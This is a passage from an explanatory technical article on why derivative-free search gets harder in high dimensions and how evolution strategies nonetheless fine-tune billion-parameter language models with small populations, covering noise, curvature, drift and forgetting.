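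A random step therefore keeps a fair chance of helping only if its length shrinks as 1/√d. Shorter steps make progress slower, and halving the distance takes about 3.4d evaluations. The engineer can find the right length without knowing R by using an old rule from Ingo Rechenberg, which lengthens the steps when more than about one in five succeed and shortens them otherwise.

Larger populations don't improve this rate. In the noise-free version of Arnold and Beyer's formula, averaging the best 27% of a large population also gains 0.2R/d per evaluation. The advantage of a large population is that many computers can score its candidates at the same time.

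### Distances between points become alike

Bayesian optimisation usually relies on a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts a candidate's score from the scores of nearby tested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate depend on some tested points being much closer to the candidate than others.

In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the squared distance between two random points is a sum of d terms that average 1/6. The distance is therefore about 0.41√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 whatever the dimension. Among 1,000 random points in two dimensions, the nearest to another random point is typically about 0.02 away. In 100 dimensions, the nearest is about 3.4 away and the farthest about 4.8, so even the nearest point is not close.

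The model's length scale ℓ sets how far information spreads. A common formula for the correlation between the scores of two points at distance r is:

correlation = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))

In a Gaussian process with a length scale ℓ of 0.5, the correlation between two typical random points is 0.51 in two dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) shows that even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions are almost independent under this model. Between tested points, the model's prediction returns to its prior mean.

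Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement, the usual rule for choosing the next point, searches locally around the incumbent when tested points are uncorrelated and the incumbent scores above the model's average. Many researchers had thought that the search would instead waste its evaluations on unexplored points at the edge of the space. If the incumbent is one standard deviation above the model's average, the next point must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with it. With ℓ at 0.5, the next point must lie within 0.55 of the incumbent, in a 24-dimensional cube where random points are about 2 apart.

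One remedy is to make the expected length scale ℓ grow with √d, where d is the number of parameters, by stretching its prior distribution by that factor. The most likely value of ℓ is then 0.5 with six parameters and about 16 with 6,392. At these values, the correlation between two typical points is about 0.14 in any dimension. Fitting to the data can still shorten or lengthen the scale for each parameter.

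Hvarfner and colleagues tested this change on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 parameters, including controlling a simulated humanoid robot. It beat the specialised high-dimensional methods on three tasks and came second on the other two. So much of the earlier failure came from an assumption in the model, not from the number of parameters alone.

### Why did rescaling work?

Later studies confirm the improvement but disagree about its cause. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traces much of the old failure to how programs fit the length scale. They start from a default value, often 0.69, and adjust it by following a gradient. In high dimensions, the gradient at such a short length scale is practically zero, so the length scale never moves. Starting at √d/10 instead matched the performance of the rescaled prior without using any prior.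 With the old default, the search behaved like random search on the tasks with 888 and 6,392 parameters.

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success at around 1,000 parameters to local search rather than to an accurate model. Their method generates some of its candidates by changing about 20 parameters of the best points found so far. They also warn that two popular test problems have a simple structure that favours long length scales, so good results on them may not carry over to other problems.

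*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that these searches learn the whole landscape. A plane in d dimensions has d + 1 unknown numbers, so 1,000 evaluations can't determine even a plane in 6,392 dimensions. The paper replaces the flexible surrogate with linear regression. An ordinary linear model always sends the search to the edge of the space, because its predictions and uncertainty grow with distance from the centre. The paper therefore first maps every point onto the surface of a sphere, where all points are equally far from the centre. This simple model matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to more than 6,000 parameters.

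The role of local search remains unsettled. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) ran seven methods on six tasks, mostly for 1,000 evaluations and with 20 random seeds each. On the tasks they examined, removing the local candidates from Hvarfner and colleagues' method made no difference, and neither did restricting the search to a region around the incumbent. These results may be compatible with those of Papenmeier and colleagues, because Papenmeier and colleagues fitted length scales without a prior. Their estimates were erratic, and local candidates made them more consistent.

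The *BO-Arena* experiments also include a search of about 20,000 evaluations that fits its model only to the latest 100. It competed well with a method designed to use all the data, which suggests that a local model is often enough. But the results come from a small set of tasks, and on three artificial functions a different method performed best each time by a clear margin. The study also found that several recent papers had compared their methods with weak or faulty versions of the standard method, so their claims for more complex surrogates need retesting.

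### Learning the shape becomes too expensive

For d parameters, CMA-ES has to store the d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries of its covariance matrix. At eight bytes per entry, that takes about 400 megabytes for 10,000 parameters (about 50 million entries) and 4 terabytes for a million.

Learning those entries is an even bigger problem than storing them. Each evaluation returns a single number, and Hansen's default settings change the matrix at a rate that falls roughly as 1/d². Adapting the full matrix therefore takes on the order of d² evaluations, or 100 million for 10,000 parameters. The engineer can use a simpler matrix instead:

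| Form of the matrix | Numbers for 10,000 parameters | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 million | Any combination of parameters |
| Diagonal plus ten directions | 110,000 | A separate scale for each parameter and ten joint movements |
| Blocks of ten parameters | 55,000 | Joint movements within each block |
| Diagonal | 10,000 | A separate scale for each parameter |
| One common scale | 1 | The overall size of the cloud |

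A diagonal matrix can represent that the knee setting needs smaller changes than the hip setting, but not that the two should change together. A matrix with blocks can represent that link if the engineer puts both settings in the same block. The simpler forms can also be learned faster because they have fewer numbers to estimate.

Low-rank perturbations reduce the computation needed to generate candidates, but they do not learn which directions are useful. For a layer whose weights form an m × n matrix, Sarkar and colleagues build each perturbation from two thin matrices with r columns each. This reduces the storage from mn numbers to (m + n)r, or from a million to 2,000 for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer with r = 1.

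### Averaging away noise takes many more evaluations

Without noise, a search that sees only scores needs more evaluations than one that sees gradients, by a factor that grows as a low power of d. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, prove that noise makes the gap much wider. They study functions shaped like a bowl, with curvature that stays between two positive limits in every direction. Each evaluation adds fresh, independent noise with standard deviation e. For at least eight parameters and a sufficiently large number of evaluations T, no method can guarantee an average error below:

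constant · √(d · e²/T)

With noisy gradients, the error can fall as 1/T, where T is the number of evaluations. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many evaluations, compared with four times as many for a search that uses only scores.

The same paper's algorithm uses only ranks, comparing two points at a time to see which scored better. Its error falls with T at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but depends more heavily on the number of parameters, with d³ in place of d.

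*On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) gives a stronger bound for the same kind of function. With d parameters and T evaluations, the best achievable error is of order d/√T, so T must grow at least as fast as d² to keep the same accuracy. For example, suppose the slope has length 1 and is spread evenly over the d parameters. The slope along each parameter is then 1/√d, and detecting a slope that small against noise of size 1 takes about d evaluations, so detecting it for all d parameters takes about d².

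For quadratic functions, Shamir proves that the error can fall faster than in the general case, as d²/T, where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of evaluations. This holds if the optimum is not at the edge of the allowed region, or if the search can test points slightly outside that region. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 with 100 parameters takes a million evaluations for a quadratic function and 100 million in the general case. With 10,000 parameters, both numbers are 10,000 times as large.

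Shamir's faster rate can beat the lower bound on error from Jamieson and colleagues, whose hardest examples are also quadratic, because the two results allow the search different regions. Jamieson and colleagues shrink the allowed region as the number of evaluations, T, grows, while Shamir keeps it fixed. With 100 parameters, noise of size 1 and 100 million evaluations, the lower bound is of order 0.001, while Shamir's method reaches an error of order 0.0001.

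For example, the one-parameter functions ½w² − 0.01w and ½w² + 0.01w have their minima at w = 0.01 and w = −0.01. Their values differ by 0.0002 at w = 0.01 but by 0.02 at w = 1. The number of evaluations needed to tell them apart is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so the search needs only a ten-thousandth as many at w = 1. For his general bound, Shamir constructs functions that are hard to distinguish at every point.

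Both papers assume that each evaluation has its own independent noise, so their bounds don't apply when several candidates are evaluated with the same random numbers. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing their results with results from that setting.

### Different definitions of regret

Regret is the gap between a point's true value and the best possible value. Simple regret counts only the point that the search returns, while average regret counts every point it tests. For quadratic functions in d dimensions, Shamir's best rate after T tests is d²/T for simple regret, but the slower d/√T for average regret. The rates differ because the distant tests that provide the most information also have poor values, which count towards average regret but not simple regret.

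The right choice depends on the application. An engineer who tests controllers in a simulator cares only about the final one, but a company that tests prices on real customers loses money on every poor test.

Some benchmark programs have used a third measure, the regret of the best point tested so far, whether or not the search could identify that point. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (Astete-Morales, Cauwet and Teytaud, 2018) compares this measure with simple regret on a function equal to the squared distance from the optimum plus noise. Each regret scales as the number of evaluations raised to the power given in the table, so a power of −1 means that ten times as many evaluations reduce the regret to a tenth.

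| Method | Returned point | Best point tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | −2/d |
| Evolution strategy with repeated scoring | −1/2 (conjectured) | −1/2 (conjectured) |
| Shamir's method for quadratics | −1 | 0 (conjectured) |

A published convergence rate means little without its definition of regret, because the points a method tests can be much better or worse than the point it returns. Random search eventually tests a point close to the optimum, but noise makes it impossible to tell which point that is. Shamir's method returns better and better points while always testing at a fixed distance from them. In simulations with two parameters, methods that estimate gradients did better than evolution strategies on simple regret, which is measured at the returned point, but worse on regret measured at the tested points.

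For random search, the difference between the measures almost disappears in high dimensions. The regret of the best point tested shrinks in proportion to the number of evaluations raised to the power −2/d, where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, that power is −0.02, so halving the regret takes about 2⁵⁰ times as many evaluations.

### When only a few directions matter

A problem has low effective dimension if the score depends mainly on a small number of directions. Suppose a controller has 10,000 weights, but only 100 independent combinations of them affect how far the robot walks. The other parts of a random step don't affect the score, so the earlier calculation applies with d equal to 100. Halving the distance in the directions that matter takes about 340 evaluations instead of 34,000. The engineer doesn't need to know which directions they are, but she has to set σ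 as if there were 100 weights. If she sets it for 10,000, each change is 100 times too small.

Usually the other directions matter a little. A rough measure of effective dimension is then the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 9,990 have 0.001, the effective dimension is about 20. Without noise, the best average improvement per evaluation for hill climbing is approximately:

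0.2 · (length of the slope)²/(sum of the curvatures)

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, except through the sum.

An engineer can test for low effective dimension by restricting the search to a subspace spanned by k random directions and increasing k until the result is nearly as good as that of the full search. The engineer can also measure the curvatures directly, but this requires accurate scores and describes only the area around the current point.

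Fitted length scales provide weaker evidence. In a task with 388 parameters, earlier work identified three as particularly important. Hvarfner and colleagues' model did not consistently identify those three after 250 evaluations, yet the search using it outperformed the other methods. On artificial functions that depend on only four or six of a much larger number of parameters, a method that assumes few parameters are important did best on average, and Hvarfner and colleagues' method came second.

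A good result from a method that assumes low dimension doesn't prove that the assumption is true. Papenmeier and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the performance of some of these methods depended on the location of the test problem's optimum.

The lower bounds are worst-case results, meaning that for every method, some function in the class is at least this hard. In Shamir's hardest examples, the sign of each coordinate of the optimum is independent of the others, so the search has to determine d signs. If only k known parameters matter, it has to determine only k signs, and the same argument gives a bound with k in place of d. If the parameters that matter aren't known in advance, the search may also need evaluations to find them.

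Shamir also shows that structure in the noise can lower the error bound. Suppose each evaluation measures a linear model's error on one randomly drawn example, so that the noise comes from the choice of example. The bound for quadratic functions then depends on the sum of the squared curvatures of these single-example scores. It is still of order d²/T if all d curvatures are large, but it falls to d/T if the sum stays small as d grows, as it does when the examples have bounded length.

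Even when a problem has low effective dimension, the search can become slow later on. In the example with ten steep directions and 9,990 nearly flat ones, hill climbing at first halves the loss in the steep directions about every 35 evaluations. Once only the loss in the flat directions remains, halving it takes about 34,000 evaluations. An engineer can stop before this slowdown if the early gains are enough, but finding the exact optimum requires searching all 10,000 dimensions.

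## How can thirty perturbations improve a model with billions of parameters?

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 perturbations per round. The worst-case bounds for noisy search in high dimensions suggest that a method that uses only scores cannot adjust that many parameters, and earlier experience seemed to support this. Qiu and colleagues write that earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more perturbations per round for networks with a few million parameters at most, though Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the 2017 work of Salimans and colleagues at 1,440.

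Each round uses thirty perturbations, so a run of 500 rounds scores 15,000 perturbed models. That is still only about one for every 500,000 parameters.

### Results with a population of 30

The method is a plain evolution strategy that scores each perturbation on its own, so N counts single perturbations here, not pairs. It turns the scores into z-scores Zᵢ and moves the parameters by:

θ(new) = θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

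The learning rate α absorbs the usual factor 1/σ. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO, using the same number of evaluations for each. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the GRPO results are for 30 sampled answers per question.

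| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed the other methods on every model, even though it used the same settings throughout and theirs were tuned for each model. In a second test, the score rewarded only answers of the right length. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes trained the model to write short strings of meaningless symbols. ES used no KL penalty, and this did not happen in any of its runs.

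Later comparisons agree that ES works but disagree about whether it beats GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES program with a different version of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and task. On Countdown with the smallest Llama model, their ES reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% in the table, but GRPO reached 37.6%. Most of the disagreement about that model therefore comes from the GRPO scores. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks. After 300 rounds with a population of 30, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

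### The useful and random parts of an update

Hoy and colleagues and, in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) independently calculated how much of an ES update goes in a useful direction. Suppose the score changes linearly with the parameters, and let g be its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase and has length |g|.

1. Split each perturbation εᵢ into a component uᵢ along the gradient and a remainder across it. The component uᵢ has a standard normal distribution.
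2. Only uᵢ affects the score, which changes by σ|g|uᵢ. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of σ|g|.
3. Dividing by that standard deviation gives Zᵢ = uᵢ. (Thirty scores are enough to estimate it fairly well, which two pairs are not.)
4. Along the gradient, the update is α times the average of uᵢ². That average has an expected value of 1, so the parameters move by α on average.
5. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the update is α times the average of N products that are positive or negative with equal probability. Its standard deviation is α/√N.
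6. Adding the squares of these sideways movements gives a total length of about α√((d − 1)/N).

With 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. If α is 0.0005, the model moves 0.0005 units in the right direction and about 7.6 units in directions unrelated to the task. But this unrelated movement is spread over all the parameters, so each one changes by only about 0.00009.

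A larger population shortens the random part of the update but leaves the length of the useful part at α. Even with 10,000 perturbations, the random part would be more than 800 times as long as the useful part, so no practical population size makes the update an accurate estimate of the gradient.

### Why the random part can be harmless

On a linear score, sideways movement costs nothing. It starts to cost something when the score curves downwards around the current parameters. Let S be the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The expected improvement from one update is then approximately:

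improvement = α|g| − α²S/(2N)

The second term is the loss caused by the random movement. It depends on the sum of the curvatures, which equals the average curvature multiplied by d. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and has a curvature of 1 in all 7 billion directions. With α at 0.0005 and 30 perturbations, the formula gives a loss of 29, far more than the score's whole range, so the search would ruin the model immediately. If only 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, the loss is about 0.000004, even though the model has moved just as far.

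*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves the same relationship for random changes to a trained model's weights: the expected harm grows with the average curvature. Although the paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning does not behave like a random change, nearly all of an ES update is random. According to *CurvZO* (2026), a tiny subset of a language model's parameters has most of the curvature. Under these conditions, ES can change the weights mostly at random without doing much harm.

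The population size N appears only in the second term. Once that term is small, adding perturbations barely improves the update. Dailey and colleagues tested this on versions of a model saved during training. For each of several population sizes, they calculated 30 separate updates and scored the results. The average improvement rose with population size until about N = 30 and then levelled off, while the length of the update kept falling as 1/√N.

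The levelling off depends on keeping α fixed. With a larger population, the engineer could take longer steps. By the same formula, the best learning rate is N|g|/S, which gives an improvement of N|g|²/(2S). A population of 300 can therefore gain ten times as much per round as one of 30, for ten times as many evaluations, until the steps become long enough to overshoot along the gradient itself. Thirty is not a special number, and a smaller population just takes more and shorter steps.

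### Why larger perturbations can give a clearer signal

The derivation so far has assumed exact scores. In these experiments the models always choose their most probable next word, so scoring the same weights twice should give the same result. But when Dailey and colleagues moved a model along a straight line through parameter space, its accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than a typical perturbation. Two nearly identical models can answer a few questions differently for reasons unrelated to the general slope. Since each perturbation lands at a random point on this jagged surface, the jumps act like noise. Scoring the same perturbation again does not reduce this noise, but scoring it on more questions does.

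Let e be the standard deviation of this noise and Q the sum of the squared curvatures. The useful part of the update shrinks from α to αρ, where:

ρ = σ|g| / √(σ²|g|² + σ⁴Q/2 + e²)

The first term under the root comes from the slope, the second from curvature and the third from noise. The random part keeps its length. Noise dominates the scores if σ is too small, and curvature dominates them if σ is too large. The useful part is largest when σ⁴ = 2e²/Q, so the best σ only doubles when the noise quadruples.

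To see how this affects the perturbed models, suppose α is 0.0005 and N is 30. Suppose also that at σ = 0.001, slope, curvature and noise each give the scores a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the curvature is spread equally over 100 directions.

| Perturbation scale (σ) | Useful part, as a share of α | Average drop of perturbed models | Share better than the parent | Expected gain of the parent |
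|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.07 points | 47% | −0.01 points |
| 0.0005 | 0.44 | 1.8 points | 6% | 0.16 points |
| 0.001 | 0.58 | 7.1 points | 0.002% | 0.23 points |
| 0.002 | 0.44 | 28 points | almost none | 0.16 points |

With the smallest perturbations, nearly half of the perturbed models score better than the unperturbed one (the parent), but mostly through luck, and the search makes no progress. At the best setting, the parent improves even though almost every perturbed model scores several points below it.

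The update can improve the model because it moves the parent a much shorter distance than the perturbations do. With 7 billion parameters and σ at 0.001, each perturbed model lies about 84 units from the parent, while the update moves the parent by 7.6 units. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes only 1/120 of the loss that each perturbation does. This loss is nearly the same for every perturbed model, because they all lie at nearly the same distance from the parent. Subtracting the average score removes what the scores have in common and leaves the differences between directions.

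### Worse perturbations, better models

Dailey and colleagues saw this in real training runs. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds, with N at 30, σ at 0.001 and α at 0.0005. Every perturbed model answered the same 800 problems in every round. At first, a good share of the perturbed models scored better than the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero and stayed there, while the parent's score continued to rise.

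The same thing happened with OLMo 2, another model with 7 billion parameters, on Sudoku. It also happened when a randomly initialised network of 60,000 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits, with 16 perturbations per round and a much larger σ of 0.04. The effect was strongest with large, fixed batches of questions.

To find out why, the researchers took saved versions of the Qwen model, drew 300 random directions for each, and scored the model at nine distances along every direction, corresponding to σ from 0.0001 to 0.002. For the original model, longer perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. After 100 rounds, longer perturbations also clearly lowered the average. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, the scores at σ = 0.001 were several standard deviations below the parent's score.

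They then compared the scores of the same directions at different distances. Directions that did relatively well with small perturbations tended to do so with large ones too. The correlations were mostly positive, though weaker when the two distances were far apart, so the ranking of bad models still contained information about which direction to move in.

As in the invented example, smaller perturbations produced more models that beat the parent. But when Dailey and colleagues trained with σ at 0.0001 or 0.00025 instead of 0.001, the model improved much less.

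Another experiment replaced the weighted sum with the best of the 30 perturbations in each round, shortened to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, although the chosen perturbation at its full length usually produced a model worse than the parent. It improved clearly less than with the weighted sum, so the other 29 scores are worth using even though they belong to worse models. The signal-and-noise calculation predicts roughly how much is lost. The best of 30 scores lies about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the useful part of the shortened perturbation is 2.04/√30, or 37%, of what the weighted sum provides.

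These experiments measure progress on the training problems. After hundreds of rounds on the same 800 problems, the parent's score is somewhat inflated because the model has been fitted to those particular problems. A perturbation would remove part of this advantage, which could account for some of the drop. This fitting is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should matter less with larger batches, yet the effect was stronger with them.

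### Three explanations for small populations

The oldest explanation is that ES estimates a gradient. As critics point out, 30 random directions cannot give an accurate estimate in a space with billions of dimensions, and the figure of 15,000 confirms this. But even an extremely inaccurate estimate can be useful if its errors point in directions that don't matter. Dailey and colleagues call their findings a paradigm shift, but their formulas are those of a noisy gradient estimate, and they acknowledge that earlier work on such methods had already described the trade-off between noise and curvature in choosing σ. They add evidence that the method works in practice even when every perturbed model is worse than its parent.

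A different explanation comes from *Neural Thickets*, where Gan and Isola (2026) argue that the weights of a large pretrained model are densely surrounded by models that are better at particular tasks. A search that draws 30 candidates would then often find several good ones and could move towards them. This fits the start of the Qwen runs, when many perturbed models beat the parent, but it can't explain the later rounds, when none did.

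The variance–curvature account, by Qiyao Liang and colleagues, concerns the shape of the whole landscape. As Gan and Isola summarise it, a small number of directions account for most of the possible improvement in fine-tuning, and a very large number of different weight settings would do equally well. A random perturbation therefore has a good chance of overlapping with a useful direction. The idea builds on *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that fine-tuning can work about as well when it adjusts only a small number of combinations of the parameters. Qiu and colleagues had suggested this as a possible reason for their own results.

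A low intrinsic dimension is not quite enough by itself, because it means only that a small subspace contains good solutions. ES moves in every direction at once, so the directions outside that subspace also have to be nearly flat. The gradient explanation needs this condition, and the variance–curvature account supplies it. Gan and Isola likewise interpret their finding as the result of a wide, flat region combined with a few directions that matter.

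Ba and colleagues provide a test of how the necessary population changes with model size. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with populations of 8 to 64. After 300 updates, the average scores were:

| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

The larger models lost less when the population was small, and Ba and colleagues conclude that bigger models need fewer perturbations. This fits a landscape in which good solutions become denser as models grow. But the largest model already scored about 0.89 after 100 updates, so it had less to gain or lose with any population. The smallest model gives clearer evidence about the effect of random movement. With eight perturbations, its score fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300, as one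 would expect if the harm from random movement had overtaken the gain.

In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues showed with a method called MeZO that a single plus-and-minus pair of perturbations per round can be enough to improve a language model. MeZO needs no backpropagation (the backward calculation that gives a gradient), so it uses about as much memory as running the model. According to Sarkar and colleagues, MeZO and related methods came close to ordinary fine-tuning on supervised tasks, where the right answers are known in advance.

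The advantage of pairs may not carry over to reasoning tasks. When Ba and colleagues compared paired and single perturbations on GSM8K, pairs improved neither the training score nor the test score. On reasoning problems, one different word near the start can make the two solutions diverge, which leaves less shared error for the subtraction to cancel.

### What the theory says about σ

Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average ES update approaches the gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012. The value of σ used in practice, 0.001, is 84 times as large, which seems to put these searches in the range where the theory predicts trouble.

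The theorem doesn't imply that they should fail, for two reasons. It gives the rate at which σ has to fall across a sequence of ever larger models, and it sets no limit for any particular model, because any single value of σ could belong to a sequence that falls fast enough. The proof also assumes that the length of the whole parameter vector stays bounded as d grows, so typical weights shrink as 1/√d. If a real model's typical weight is 0.02, a σ of 0.001 changes it by about 5%, and comparing σ with 0.000012 is little help in judging whether that is too much.

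The predicted trouble also comes from a specific source. For a score with linear, quadratic and cubic terms, Sarkar and colleagues show that the average update is:

gradient + (σ²/2) · (a term that depends only on the cubic part)

The quadratic part cancels out because it affects a perturbation and its opposite equally. Curvature can therefore make a perturbed model much worse than its parent without changing the average update. The cubic term can grow as σ²d, which makes the update diverge when σ shrinks too slowly. This happens only if the cubic effects add up across very many directions, which they may not do in a landscape that is flat in most directions.

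The theorem helps identify what these searches are doing. If σ = 0.001 were small enough for the score to be nearly linear, perturbations would leave the average score unchanged. In the experiments of Dailey and colleagues, perturbations lowered it sharply later in training, so the search was working outside the linear region. There, its average update follows the slope of a smoothed score, which may differ from the slope at the parent.

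The theorem also covers only how far the average over infinitely many perturbations is from the gradient, not how far an estimate from 30 perturbations is from that average. Reducing σ to satisfy the theorem would bring the average closer to the gradient but, with noisy scores, would make the estimate of that average less accurate.

### Models that start from random weights

The explanations based on flat directions all rely in some way on pretraining having already brought the model to a good region. Evidence on models that start from random weights is mixed. The small digit-recognition network improved with 16 perturbations per round, so pretraining is not strictly necessary. But that network had only 60,000 parameters, so the random part of its updates was only about 60 times as long as the useful part.

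Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and found that they needed large populations. They could afford them because of EGGROLL, the method behind their low-rank perturbations. Normally each perturbed model needs its own copy of every weight matrix, which makes poor use of a GPU. If A and B are the two thin matrices that make up EGGROLL's perturbation of a weight matrix M, the output of the perturbed layer for an input x is:

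x·Mᵀ + (σ/√r) · (x·B)·Aᵀ

Here r is the number of columns in A and B. The GPU can calculate the first part for the whole population in one large operation, and the second part takes little computation. The researchers report that large populations run about a hundred times as fast as they do with ordinary perturbations, and at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each perturbation has a low rank, but the sum of many does not. The difference between the resulting update and an ordinary ES update shrinks in proportion to 1/r.

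One study tested populations from 2 to 1,048,576 on a small recurrent network that uses only 8-bit integers and predicts text one character at a time. The network's best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by ordinary gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies train better than gradient descent. The results do suggest that populations of around 30 depend on starting from a pretrained model, at least for language.

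### Drift and forgetting

Random sideways movement may not affect the task being trained, but it accumulates like a random walk, so after T rounds the squared distance from the original model should be about α²dT/N. Hoy and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30.

| Rounds | Predicted distance | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
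|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The agreement is very close even though the formula contains nothing about the tasks, so almost all the movement was random. The ES and GRPO updates were nearly perpendicular, but models with weights part of the way between the two final versions performed about as well as either of them, as one would expect if changing the weights barely affects performance along most of the distance between them.

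A change to the weights that barely affects performance on the new task can still affect the model's other abilities. In the same runs, ES accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO ended at 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 rounds per task instead of 100 raised accuracy on each individual task but made the model lose much of what it had learned on earlier ones.

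Abdi and colleagues found a similar loss within a single task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rounds of ES, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 rounds, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from the original as the GRPO model had.

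The random-walk calculation may explain why that decline continues. The search corrects random movement that harms Countdown performance because the harm shows up in the scores, but it doesn't correct movement that harms only common sense, which the scores don't measure. The expected harm to an old skill is α²T/(2N) times the sum of its curvatures, so it keeps growing with the number of rounds, T, even after performance on the new task stops improving.

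Ba and colleagues argue that large drift need not cause forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, yet mostly kept their other abilities. For each of three models trained on GSM8K, the average chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts on five other tasks rose slightly with ES and fell with GRPO. After harder mathematical training, a fourth model's average accuracy on four other benchmarks rose from 42.9% to 44.0% with ES and to 45.6% with GRPO. Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting, because that study trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so the same explanation could apply to their results.

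In another experiment, Ba and colleagues undid the smaller weight changes after training. For Qwen2.5-7B, resetting 93% of the changed weights to their original values kept accuracy on the trained task broadly stable and reduced the model's total distance from the original by about 40%. Resetting small changes could therefore remove some of the useless drift with little compute, though its effect on forgetting would need a separate test.

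Drift also depends on the computing budget. Suppose the model has to move a total distance D along the gradient to learn a task, and the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. If noise is negligible, each of T rounds has to contribute D/T, so α equals D/T. Putting this into the random-walk formula gives:

squared drift = D² · d/(N · T)

The product N · T is the total number of perturbed models that the search scores. Thirty perturbations per round for 1,000 rounds should therefore cause the same drift as 3,000 per round for ten rounds, provided the longer steps in the ten-round search don't overshoot. An engineer who wants less drift has to run more evaluations, either by enlarging the population or by taking more, shorter steps. She should also stop when the new task's held-out score levels off, because further rounds add only random movement.
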